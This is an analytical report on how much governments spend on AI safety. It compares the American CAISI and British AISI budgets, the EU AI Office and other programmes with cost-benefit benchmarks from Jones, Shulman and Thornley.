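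In separate slides from August 2025, Jones studies that other cost through a thought experiment in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. How much risk people should accept depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them. Under one standard assumption, they would accept a 33% risk. If extra income loses its value faster, the figure falls to 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even people with little use for more income would accept about 25%, because they would be trading one risk of death against another. By the same logic, a safety measure that delays medical progress loses lives as well as money, and the model of safety spending leaves those lives out.

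Lashkari also questions how the model handles uncertainty. Jones gives each input a value or a range and calculates expected benefits. People often dislike not knowing the odds, and economists can represent this by assuming that a decision-maker prepares for the worst odds they consider possible. This caution would raise spending if only the size of the danger were uncertain. But if the worst case also includes the possibility that safety spending achieves nothing, the same caution is a reason to spend less.

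The model also assumes that the country chooses one level of spending for the whole period and never revises it, but information about the danger will arrive as AI develops. Lashkari cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on adopting a risky technology while learning about it. A government that can learn has a reason to start with a moderate programme, find out what works, and expand or cut it later. This supports spending something now even when the one-off calculation gives zero, because early spending also provides information about how well later spending would work.

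Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly, which seems "incontrovertible" to her. But Jones values extinction as the sum of each person's loss, and she isn't sure that this reflects what societies are actually willing to pay to avoid it. She also notes that he doesn't say who would do the spending. In his model, a single person pays for safety and receives all the benefit. A country that pays receives only part of the benefit, so even a correct figure for the world as a whole would not be enough to determine any one government's budget.

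### What Jones recommends now

Jones has become more careful about the exact figures but has kept his view of their general size. His January 2025 draft described spending at least 1.8% of GDP as "likely optimal", and the March version changed this to "could be optimal". Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying that he can't give the right number, "but the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

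In talks, Jones usually proposes spending much less than the model implies. He told an audience at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in September 2025 that $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, would be easy to justify even for people who care only about themselves. In *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) guessed that companies and others were spending perhaps $1 billion on AI safety, and concluded that the world was probably underinvesting by a factor of 100. He also called the effect of another billion dollars on the risk "a tricky question".

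We can test Jones's recommended $100 billion a year without his model. It comes to $1 trillion over ten years. If we value each of 340 million American lives at $10 million, that spending breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, such as from 1% to 0.97%. Removing 3% of the danger with a trillion dollars seems achievable, though that is a judgement. Jones's baseline curve gives a cut of only 0.011 points, so his central assumption would not support his recommendation. The first trillion dollars would have to be about two and a half times as effective as that curve implies. This is a far weaker requirement than the one for spending 15.8% of GDP, and someone could reasonably accept it while rejecting the model's larger results.

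Jones (2026) repeated the $100 billion figure in his May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He called the $100,000-per-person calculation "incomplete" because it ignores effectiveness, but said the intuition was correct.

At the San Francisco event, Jones also proposed that governments fund some of this safety research with a large tax on the computer chips that companies use to train AI. He suggested a tax of ten times the price because a 10% tax would probably change nothing. The tax would also slow AI development, which Jones sees as an advantage, though it would delay cures for diseases. This supports Lashkari's point, because the policy Jones favours would cause a large loss that does not appear in any safety budget.

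By mid-2026 Jones had become more worried. In a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) published, he explained that most production depends on a chain of tasks, so AI can't transform the economy until it can do nearly all of them, which could take decades. But breaking one link can be enough to cause damage. An AI system that hacks as well as the best human could attack the electricity grid or the financial system long before AI makes everyone rich. In the model, a shorter wait before the danger arrives raises the best budget only slightly, from 15.8% to 16.9% of GDP, because the country has fewer years in which to spend. After the correction for units, a five-year wait more clearly favours spending, because each dollar lowers the risk by as much as it does with a longer wait, while people have more years of life left to lose and the discount is smaller.

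## What do the American and British AI institutes receive?

Jones thinks $100 billion a year would be easy to justify. The closest thing governments have to the programme he describes is a pair of institutes that test advanced AI systems, one American and one British. As of December 2026, the American institute receives about $10 million a year and the British one about £60 million. In October 2026, the Treasury announced another £120 million for the British institute.

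Both institutes date from November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The American one, CAISI, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's official measurement standards. Its staff test AI systems for abilities that threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. They also look for security flaws and assess Chinese models. Companies take part voluntarily.

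### A floor for NIST and a ceiling for CAISI

Congress pays for CAISI through an annual appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a given sum in a given year. Fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025, but President Trump did not sign the appropriation until 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. NIST therefore learned its budget almost four months into the year.

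The statement accompanying the law directs NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI. According to Federal Budget IQ, CAISI's $10 million is part of that $55 million. The $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could have spent $6 million on CAISI and still followed the direction, as long as it spent at least $55 million on AI overall.

The $10 million has also barely changed since the institute opened. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024, its first year, and then funded 2025 mostly by extending the previous year's levels. Prices have risen since, so the same sum now buys less.

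NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives totals for all of the agency's AI work, including CAISI and other research on measuring how AI systems perform.

| NIST's AI work | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | $51 million | $56 million | $73 million |
| Staff positions | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| Full-time equivalent staff | 67 | 82 | 111 |
| Money committed during the year | $38 million | $70 million (planned) | $73 million |

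In 2025 NIST committed only about three quarters of its AI appropriation to salaries, contracts and other costs. It planned to use up the remainder in 2026 by committing $14 million more than that year's appropriation. So the appropriation is a fairly poor guide to how much work NIST does in any one year, though commitments and appropriations should roughly match over several years.

The 93 positions cover all of NIST's AI work, and CAISI has only some of them. Under the 2027 request, each additional full-time employee would cost about $203,000 a year in salary and benefits, so $10 million could pay for 49 people if CAISI spent it on nothing else. But the request would put only a third of the new money into staff. At that proportion, $10 million would support about 16 people, plus their computing, equipment and contracts. The true number is probably between 16 and 49, and CAISI may also borrow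 staff from elsewhere in NIST.

### Ten million or eleven

NIST uses a different starting figure from Congress. In its budget submission, it describes CAISI's "existing base" as $11 million and requests $16 million more, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, shows CAISI's budget rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million.

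The difference between $27 million and $28 million comes from an adjustment for rising costs. NIST requested a $17.0 million increase for all its AI work. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, splits this into $16.053 million to expand CAISI and $0.947 million of adjustments to the existing budget. The slides attribute the whole $17.0 million to CAISI.

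The same adjustment may explain why NIST starts from $11 million when Congress allowed $10 million. Adding $0.947 million to $10 million gives $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million. Adding the $16.053 million to the unrounded figure gives exactly $27 million. If that is how NIST got its $11 million, the slides include the adjustment twice. The match could be a coincidence, though, because the adjustment covers all of NIST's AI work and CAISI is less than a fifth of that.

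The most defensible figures are therefore $10 million for 2026 and $27 million requested for 2027. The $28 million figure is the same request plus $1 million for costs that mostly arise elsewhere in NIST.

The request includes $16 million in new money, of which NIST would spend $11 million on rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems. This $11 million is separate from the existing budget, but the committee's briefing calls it "a base of $11 million", which makes the existing budget look like part of the new money.

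### What the extra $16 million would buy

The only increase in NIST's 2027 budget request is for CAISI. The administration wants to cut the agency's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. About two thirds of that cut comes from dropping one-off projects that members of Congress had added, but the quantum and biotechnology programmes would each lose about a third of their money.

Besides the $11 million for rapid testing, the request includes $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of the most advanced models, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST presents the whole increase as speeding up innovation and strengthening America's position against foreign competitors. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons clearly counts as AI safety spending, but checking whether it protects American values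 probably doesn't. The comparisons below count all of CAISI's budget as safety spending, so they slightly overstate the American figure.

The money would create 34 positions, including five AI research scientists, five specialists in evaluating AI systems and two senior experts in offensive hacking. NIST expects to fill them gradually, so it budgets for 25 full-time staff in the first year. Most of the scientists and engineers would earn about $144,000 to $169,000. Pay and benefits come to $5.1 million. Most of the rest would go on research contracts, other outside services, communications and utilities, and equipment.

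NIST measures the result by counting published reports on its tests of advanced models. With the increase, it expects to publish eight in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without the increase, it expects four in 2027 and five a year from 2029. This count doesn't measure how much any report would lower the risk. In 2027, the $16 million would pay for four additional reports and whatever else the new staff can do.

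### What Congress has done with the request

The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the 2027 bill in May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). Gates and Szakal showed that it would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested and 14% less than in 2026. If the House accepted the full increase for CAISI, other laboratory programmes would have to shrink slightly more than the administration proposed. The bill also sets aside $274.6 million in NIST's research account for projects chosen by individual members, more than ten times what the administration wants for CAISI.

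The Senate Appropriations Committee published a more generous version in mid-November. Its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST, against the $854 million requested. Neither total determines CAISI's share. For 2026, that figure came from the statement accompanying the final law, and the House and Senate still have to agree on a final law for 2027.

Meanwhile, the government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that normally holds agencies at the previous year's rate of spending. It expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, which described funding levels as still unsettled in November. At last year's rate, CAISI would receive only about $2 million for the first ten weeks of the fiscal year. That makes it hard to start a new testing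 programme, because NIST can't count on the increase until Congress passes it.

### Why an authorization is not money

Much of the news about larger budgets for CAISI concerns authorizations. Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. An authorization law creates the programme, sets out its duties and often names a sum that Congress may provide later. An appropriation then provides the money, which can be less than the authorized sum or zero.

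According to the text on the legislative tracking site BillSponsor, H.R. 8516 would have NIST's director establish the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations". If the bill became law and Congress then appropriated nothing, the centre would have no money.

Congress can also fund a body without passing a law to authorize it, as it has done with CAISI since 2024. Committees in both chambers approved bills to authorize the centre that year, FedScoop reported at the time. The House bill, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would have set up only a centre and a consortium of outside organisations, while the Senate bill had several unrelated provisions. Neither became law.

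Obernolte tried again in 2026 with the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved 29 to 0 in June. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is twice what CAISI received in 2026 but $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027.

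Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

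The committee accepted amendments by voice vote that added to the centre's work. They cover standards for AI agents, research into how AI systems reach their outputs, and tracking how far AI can carry out AI research by itself. The centre would have to do all of this within the same $20 million.

The $100 million figure also appears in the Great American AI Act, a wider draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would establish CAISI in law and block many state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The block on state laws is much more contentious than the centre's budget, so combining them makes the funding harder to pass. In July, some of the draft's other provisions, on audits and transparency reports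 for AI developers, became a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Even if H.R. 9363 passes before then, CAISI's budget will depend on the appropriators.

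Authorization has some value even without money. The Commerce Department can now rename the centre, change its duties or close it without asking Congress, and an authorizing law would make each of these harder. It would also give supporters a number to cite when appropriators set the budget.

### A new name and no permanent director

The department has already used this freedom to rename the institute. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The latest name follows President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". H.R. 9363 would give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

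The leadership has changed even faster. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, an agency with about 2,700 positions, is now also the centre's acting director.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. This undermines the only measure NIST offered for its 2027 request, the number of published reports. A test can still reduce risk if only the developer sees the results, because the developer can fix the problem. But other companies can't learn from unpublished results, and outsiders can't judge whether the centre's work is any good. The Associated Press contrasted this with the government's crash tests for cars, whose results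 are public.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of the White House's own offices. Critics fear this will let politics or the interests of AI companies shape the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

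These events make the $10 million a less useful measure than it looks. A centre with a steady director and a public record of its tests could do more with the same money, and a larger budget would not by itself provide either.

### The British institute

The British government started with more money, setting aside an initial £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) to emphasise threats such as cyberattacks and weapons over issues like bias.

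AISI does much the same work as CAISI on a larger scale. Its researchers test models for dangerous abilities, often before companies release them, and study how to keep capable systems under human control. They also maintain Inspect, free software that other organisations can use to run their own tests. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, compared with the 93 positions NIST has for all its AI work.

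The British institute's budget was £66 million in 2025/26. The government then planned £60 million a year until 2029/30, which it described as maintaining current operations. That is a 9% cut in the first year, before inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, 16% less than the institute's budget that year. The institute could probably keep most of its staff on that budget, but it would have trouble paying for more computing as models become more expensive to test.

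On 24 October 2026 the Treasury announced the additional £120 million as part of the Chancellor's plan for AI. Its effect on the annual budget depends on the period it covers. Spread evenly over the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, it would raise the budget by £30 million a year to £90 million. Spread over the three years from April 2027, it would raise the budget by £40 million a year to £100 million. Either way, it more than reverses the planned cut and raises the four-year total from £240 million to £360 million. These figures exclude the separate British money for biosecurity and cyber defence.

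The British plan also covers a longer period. AISI's managers have had a planned budget up to 2030, whereas CAISI's have funding until 11 December. Ministers can change a plan, as they did in the October announcement, but a manager who has one can offer a researcher a three-year post more confidently.

### The ratio between them

The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one eighth of the British institute's. CAISI's current budget is $10 million, and £60 million for the British institute is $80 million at $1.33 to the pound, which gives the same ratio. The table below uses that exchange rate to compare each British budget with CAISI's current budget and with the $27 million the administration has requested.

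| British budget for one year | In dollars | Multiple of CAISI's $10 million | Multiple of the $27 million request |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million (plan before October 2026) | $80 million | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| £66 million (2025/26) | $88 million | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| £90 million (increase spread over four years) | $120 million | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| £100 million (increase spread over three years) | $133 million | 13.3 | 4.9 |

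The exchange rate matters much less than the choice of budget. At $1.25 to the pound the first ratio would be 7.5, and at $1.40 it would be 8.4. The October increase raises the ratio from 8 to 12 or 13. If Congress grants the American request in full, the ratio would then fall below 5.

Comparing AISI with CAISI alone leaves out the rest of NIST's AI work, some of which concerns the reliability and security of AI systems. Counting all of it as safety spending would raise the American figure to $56 million for 2026 and $73 million in the 2027 request. Both are still below the $80 million Britain planned to spend on AISI before the October increase. The $100 million a year in Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would exceed that plan, but not the budget of $120 million or more that the increase implies if Britain spends it by 2030.

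## What else do governments spend on AI safety?

The budgets of CAISI and AISI are public. Most other government funding for AI safety is part of larger programmes or is reported as a single sum with no dates, so any total is partly an estimate.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union has gone further in regulating AI by law than the United States or Britain. Its AI Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces them. Since August 2026 the office has had the power to demand documents, test models, ask for source code and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Christoph (2026) pointed out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum fine for Alphabet could exceed €9 billion.

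The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the office's funding as €46.5 million, a figure from the Center for Future Generations, but doesn't specify the period it covers, so the yearly cost is unclear.

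In 2025 the Commission proposed making the office responsible for supervising many more AI systems. Its costing of that proposal, published by the Council of the EU, is a better guide to what the office spends. The Commission calculated that the expansion would take 53 full-time staff and cost €7.7 million in 2027, or about €146,000 a person. At that rate, the whole office costs roughly €20 million a year and the safety unit about €6 million.

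The expansion would add staff without increasing the EU budget. Fifteen of the 53 would move from other work in the office, and the Commission would pay for the rest by shifting funds within the Digital Europe programme, which exists partly to speed up the development and use of AI.

In 2025 the office also invited bids for €9 million of technical support in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*. If that contract runs for three years, the EU spends about €9 million (about $10 million) a year on the safety of advanced AI, the same as CAISI's budget.

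Christoph reported that the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units, which would cost about €29 million a year at the Commission's rate. Filling the posts may be harder than paying for them. Transformer found that advertised salaries were $55,000 to $120,000, hiring took months and staff had to be EU citizens. At least two people had left for AISI. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission was still recruiting as enforcement began.

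### Other national institutes

Several governments have announced funding for their own AI safety institutes. In 2024, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years. Singapore put S$50 million into a research centre on trustworthy technology in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024. Australia announced A$29.9 million in late 2025. India's national AI programme gives 204.6 million rupees, a little over $2 million, to its "safe and trusted AI" strand over five years.

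Other countries built their institutes out of existing bodies, so the institutes' costs are hard to separate from those of their hosts. Japan placed its institute in a government technology agency, and South Korea placed its own in a state research laboratory. France's institute, created in 2025, coordinates existing public bodies and is not a separate legal entity. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a similar network, and the Chinese government has published no budget for it. In all these cases the host organisations pay most of the salaries, so people may be doing the work even where the institute's budget is small or missing.

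A small institute can also achieve more than its budget suggests by reusing others' work. AISI gives away its testing software. Christoph describes an international network that includes Japan and South Korea and is developing shared methods for evaluating models.

### Research grants

The clearest American example of a public grant programme for AI safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. In 2023 it offered $20 million for research on how to give strong assurance that machine-learning systems will behave safely. The money was not entirely public, because part of it came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation Shulman had advised.

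NSF spends over $700 million a year on AI, according to its page *Super Intelligence*, which it renamed after a September 2026 executive order changed the government's term for AI. Twenty million dollars is about 3% of that. The total covers basic research, the use of AI in other sciences and studies of AI's effects on the economy. Some of it surely pays for work on reliability, but the page doesn't list that amount separately.

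The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a successor of sorts, a programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) with CAISI and NSF to understand how models work inside, keep them under control and make them resistant to attack. The plan attached no money to the programme.

DARPA already funds AI Quantified, which looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, and SABER, which attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, has funded TrojAI, which looks for hidden triggers planted in a model. These projects are meant to produce systems that soldiers and analysts can trust, and only some of the results would help with a model that resists human control.

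Britain's largest research programme in this area is Safeguarded AI, which aims to produce mathematical proof that an AI system will stay within set limits. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to it, or about £15 million a year over four years. That is a small part of the £220 million that DSIT (2025), the department responsible for both ARIA and AISI, planned for ARIA in 2026/27. The government also put about £8 million into a Laboratory for AI Security Research, according to a forum post by Marsh.

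The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in 2025 with £15 million, pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems do what people intend. Adding it to a total as a separate item would count some money twice, because part of its funding comes from the budgets of AISI and other public bodies, such as ARIA and the Canadian institute. Companies and charities provide the rest.

### The October 2026 package in Britain

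The British Budget of October 2026 shows most clearly how much a total depends on definitions. A Reuters story, published by Dunya News as *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), used the word "security" for a package of about £600 million. Four days later, *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the total at more than £700 million, after the Chancellor had added two more items.

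The table combines the sums in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) with Koopman's additions and the industrial items listed in Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026).

| Item | Sum | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Making AI safer |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Making AI safer |
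| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Protection from threats |
| Vulnerability centre | £70 million | Protection from threats |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Protection from threats |
| Cyber security in public services | £24 million | Protection from threats |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Promoting AI |
| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | £60 million | Promoting AI |
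| Local AI partnerships | £30 million | Promoting AI |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million | Research on the economy |
| Chip design academy | £18 million | Promoting AI |

These items total £670 million, of which £160 million (24%) would make AI itself safer. Including the National Agentic Security Unit in the £160 million is a judgement. The unit will detect AI agents that operate outside their intended controls and will respond to incidents, so it deals with systems already in use and does not test new ones. It belongs with safety spending because its purpose is to keep AI under control.

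Almost half of the money protects people from threats that AI may worsen. The biosecurity initiative includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for monitoring diseases and developing treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as a non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccine development. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it would "ensure Britain leads the world in AI safety and security", but the lab's first projects would be just as useful against a natural outbreak.

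The Cabinet Office also says the lab has up to £300 million in backing. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed two thirds of that, mostly as credits for using their models. The credits cost the government nothing, and they probably cost the companies less than their face value.

The cyber money has a more immediate cause. It was announced after a week in which flaws in the web programming language PHP had pushed government websites across Europe offline, Stan reported, and Narayan had said that AI tools had found 500 unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. The vulnerability centre will use AI to look for such flaws in critical infrastructure, and the Cyber Shield will use AI agents to improve the country's defences, but neither will make a model less likely to help an attacker.

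Comparing budgets with cost-benefit calculations requires distinguishing between protecting people from threats and making AI safer. Shulman and Thornley allocate a separate $300 billion to pandemics, so biosecurity spending is not comparable to their $10 billion for AI.

### Money for promoting AI

Governments spend far more on making AI more capable and widely used than on AI safety. By July 2026, US federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI to speed up science. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reported that the programme had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The commitment is 500 times CAISI's annual budget, though it may cover several years.

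Britain's 2025 Spending Review included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support "national AI champions", according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The government has since announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, which includes £750 million for a national supercomputer, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. Safety researchers, as well as companies, might use the supercomputer.

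Three governments have put safety and promotion into a single programme, which allows a cleaner comparison.

| Programme | Total | For safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, 2025 | £2 billion | £240 million | 12% |
| Canada's AI package, 2024 | C$2.4 billion | C$50 million | 2% |
| IndiaAI Mission, 2024 | 103.7 billion rupees | 0.2 billion rupees | 0.2% |

The share of public AI spending that goes to safety is six times as large in Britain as in Canada, and about 60 times as large as in India. A low share is not necessarily a mistake, because computing centres cost far more than testing teams, and AI for science may well repay what governments spend on it. But public spending that makes AI more capable may also add to the dangers that testing teams look for.

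HM Treasury argues that the economic gains from AI depend on infrastructure and services that can withstand AI-enabled attacks. This gives ministers a reason to fund safety even if they doubt that AI poses a risk of global catastrophe. It is a stronger reason to fund cyber defence than research on controlling future systems, though, because cyber defence protects businesses now.

### A narrow total and a broad one

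The narrow total covers only spending on making AI itself safer. The table converts each sum to dollars a year, at $1.33 to the pound and $1.18 to the euro. The Canadian and Indian sums cover five years. The table uses an assumed period of five years for Singapore's sum and four for the British and Australian sums, since the October package gives no periods for its main items.

| Programme | Approximate yearly spending |
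|---|---|
| AISI, including the October increase | $120 million |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | $20 million |
| National Agentic Security Unit | $13 million |
| CAISI | $10 million |
| EU AI Office, safety unit and technical support | $10 million |
| Singapore | $8 million |
| Canada | $7 million |
| Australia | $5 million |
| India | $0.5 million |
| **Total** | **$194 million** |

Britain accounts for almost four fifths of this total, which leaves out some spending. If Japan, South Korea, France and China each spend as much as Canada, and American research grants continue at $10 million a year, roughly the pace of the NSF programme, the narrow total rises to about $230 million.

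The broad total also includes spending on protection against AI-enabled threats and on more general work on AI's reliability. The British biosecurity and cyber items add about $106 million a year, the rest of NIST's AI work $46 million, the other staff of the EU AI Office $17 million and Britain's security research laboratory perhaps $3 million. These bring the broad total to about $400 million.

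Both totals could be wrong by a wide margin. Without the October package, the narrow total would be about $180 million. China is probably the largest gap, since the $7 million counted for it is only a placeholder, and it has a large AI industry and many state laboratories. The totals also leave out DARPA and IARPA, which could add tens of millions of dollars.

The broad total depends more on what is counted than on how accurately it is measured. Counting all of NSF's AI research would raise it to $1.1 billion, although most of that research has little to do with safety. The total includes British biosecurity spending because ministers announced it as part of an AI package, but excludes American biodefence spending, which was not presented as AI spending. The Biden administration's request for pandemic preparedness and biodefence, which Shulman and Thornley used, was almost $18 billion a year,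 more than 40 times the broad total.

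## How large is the gap?

The United States gives CAISI between a hundredth and a thirty-thousandth of what the main calculations support. Britain's gap is far smaller, and by one measure it has nearly closed. Most of the spread comes from disagreement about how much each dollar improves safety. The rest depends on whose spending is counted, because governments are not the largest funders of this work.

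### The ratios

Jones's threshold of 1% of GDP is now about $330 billion, up from the $310 billion that Gilson gave in January. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress put American GDP at an annual rate of $33.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. The higher growth rate in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) adds only about $50 billion to that.

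British GDP was £3.0 trillion in 2025, according to ICAEW's *Chart of the week* (2026). The Office for National Statistics (2026) estimated that it was 4.3% higher in cash terms in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Growth at that rate would put annual GDP at about £3.1 trillion, 1% of which is £31 billion.

| Benchmark for one year | Actual or proposed budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of US GDP, $330 billion | CAISI, $10 million | 33,000 |
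| 1% of US GDP, $330 billion | CAISI as requested for 2027, $27 million | 12,000 |
| 1% of US GDP, $330 billion | All of NIST's AI work, $56 million | 5,900 |
| Jones's usual proposal in talks, $100 billion | CAISI, $10 million | 10,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's AI component, $1 billion | CAISI, $10 million | 100 |
| Shulman and Thornley's AI component, $1 billion | CAISI as requested for 2027, $27 million | 37 |
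| Shulman and Thornley's AI component, $1 billion | All of NIST's AI work, $56 million | 18 |
| 1% of British GDP, £31 billion | AISI, £60 million | 520 |
| 1% of British GDP, £31 billion | AISI with the October increase, £90 million | 340 |
| The AI component as a share of British GDP, £95 million | AISI, £60 million | 1.6 |
| The AI component as a share of British GDP, £95 million | AISI with the October increase, £90 million | 1.1 |

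The last two rows apply Shulman and Thornley's American proposal to Britain. Their $1 billion a year is about 0.003% of American GDP, and the same share of British GDP is £95 million. With the October increase, AISI alone receives roughly that much, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme brings the British total above it. If their figure for AI is right, the United States spends far too little and Britain spends about the right share of its GDP.

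The British case for spending 1% of GDP is also weaker than the American one. The $10 million value of preventing one American death is about 100 years of US GDP per person, while the British road-safety value of £2.4 million is about 53 years of British GDP per person. Applying Jones's reasoning to Britain would therefore give roughly half his share, and the 520 in the table would fall to about 260.

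Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At Jones's 1% threshold, the country would spend more than that on AI safety alone. The same report estimates that the federal government put $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, or about $1.7 billion a year. Even Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion is large by that standard, because it equals more than half of average annual federal spending on AI of every kind.

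An anonymous forum user, Impatient_Longtermist (2025), made an earlier estimate of the gap in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). The post, written with AI help, put worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million and concluded from Jones's paper that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The upper figure is too low because the post took 8% of GDP to be $1.5 trillion, when it was about $2.3 trillion. The top of the range should be about 23,000. The $100 million also looks too low, given what charities alone gave a year later.

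### What the institutes must achieve to pay for themselves

The ratios compare budgets with benchmarks that depend on guesses about how effective the spending would be. Break-even figures don't require those guesses. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, CAISI's $10 million budget breaks even if it prevents one expected American death a year. That would lower each person's annual risk by about 3 in a billion, averaged over 340 million people.

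The table gives the same calculation for AISI, using the British road-safety value. Its last two rows use Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5/9 of the population and Ord's estimate of AI risk, which works out to about 0.1% a year.

| | CAISI | AISI before October | AISI with the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | £60 million | £90 million |
| Value of preventing one death | $10 million | £2.41 million | £2.41 million |
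| Expected deaths to prevent | 1 | 25 | 37 |
| Cut in each person's risk | 2.9 in a billion | 360 in a billion | 540 in a billion |
| Cut in the yearly chance of a global catastrophe | 5.3 in a billion | 650 in a billion | 970 in a billion |
| Share of the yearly AI risk, on Ord's estimate | 1 part in 200,000 | 1 part in 1,600 | 1 part in 1,100 |

Other official values for preventing a death barely change this. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, CAISI has to prevent 0.7 of a death, and at the Health and Safety Executive's value for a death at work, AISI has to prevent 27 instead of 25. Delay matters more, because discounting at 7% roughly doubles every requirement if this year's work doesn't lower the risk until ten years from now.

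To justify its cost, AISI's original £60 million budget has to cut each person's risk by about 120 times as much as CAISI's budget does. This is because AISI's budget is eight times as large, Britain has about a fifth as many people, and British officials value each life at about a third of the American figure. By the two governments' own methods, the same cut in the chance of a worldwide catastrophe is worth about 15 times as much to the United States as to Britain, yet Britain spends more.

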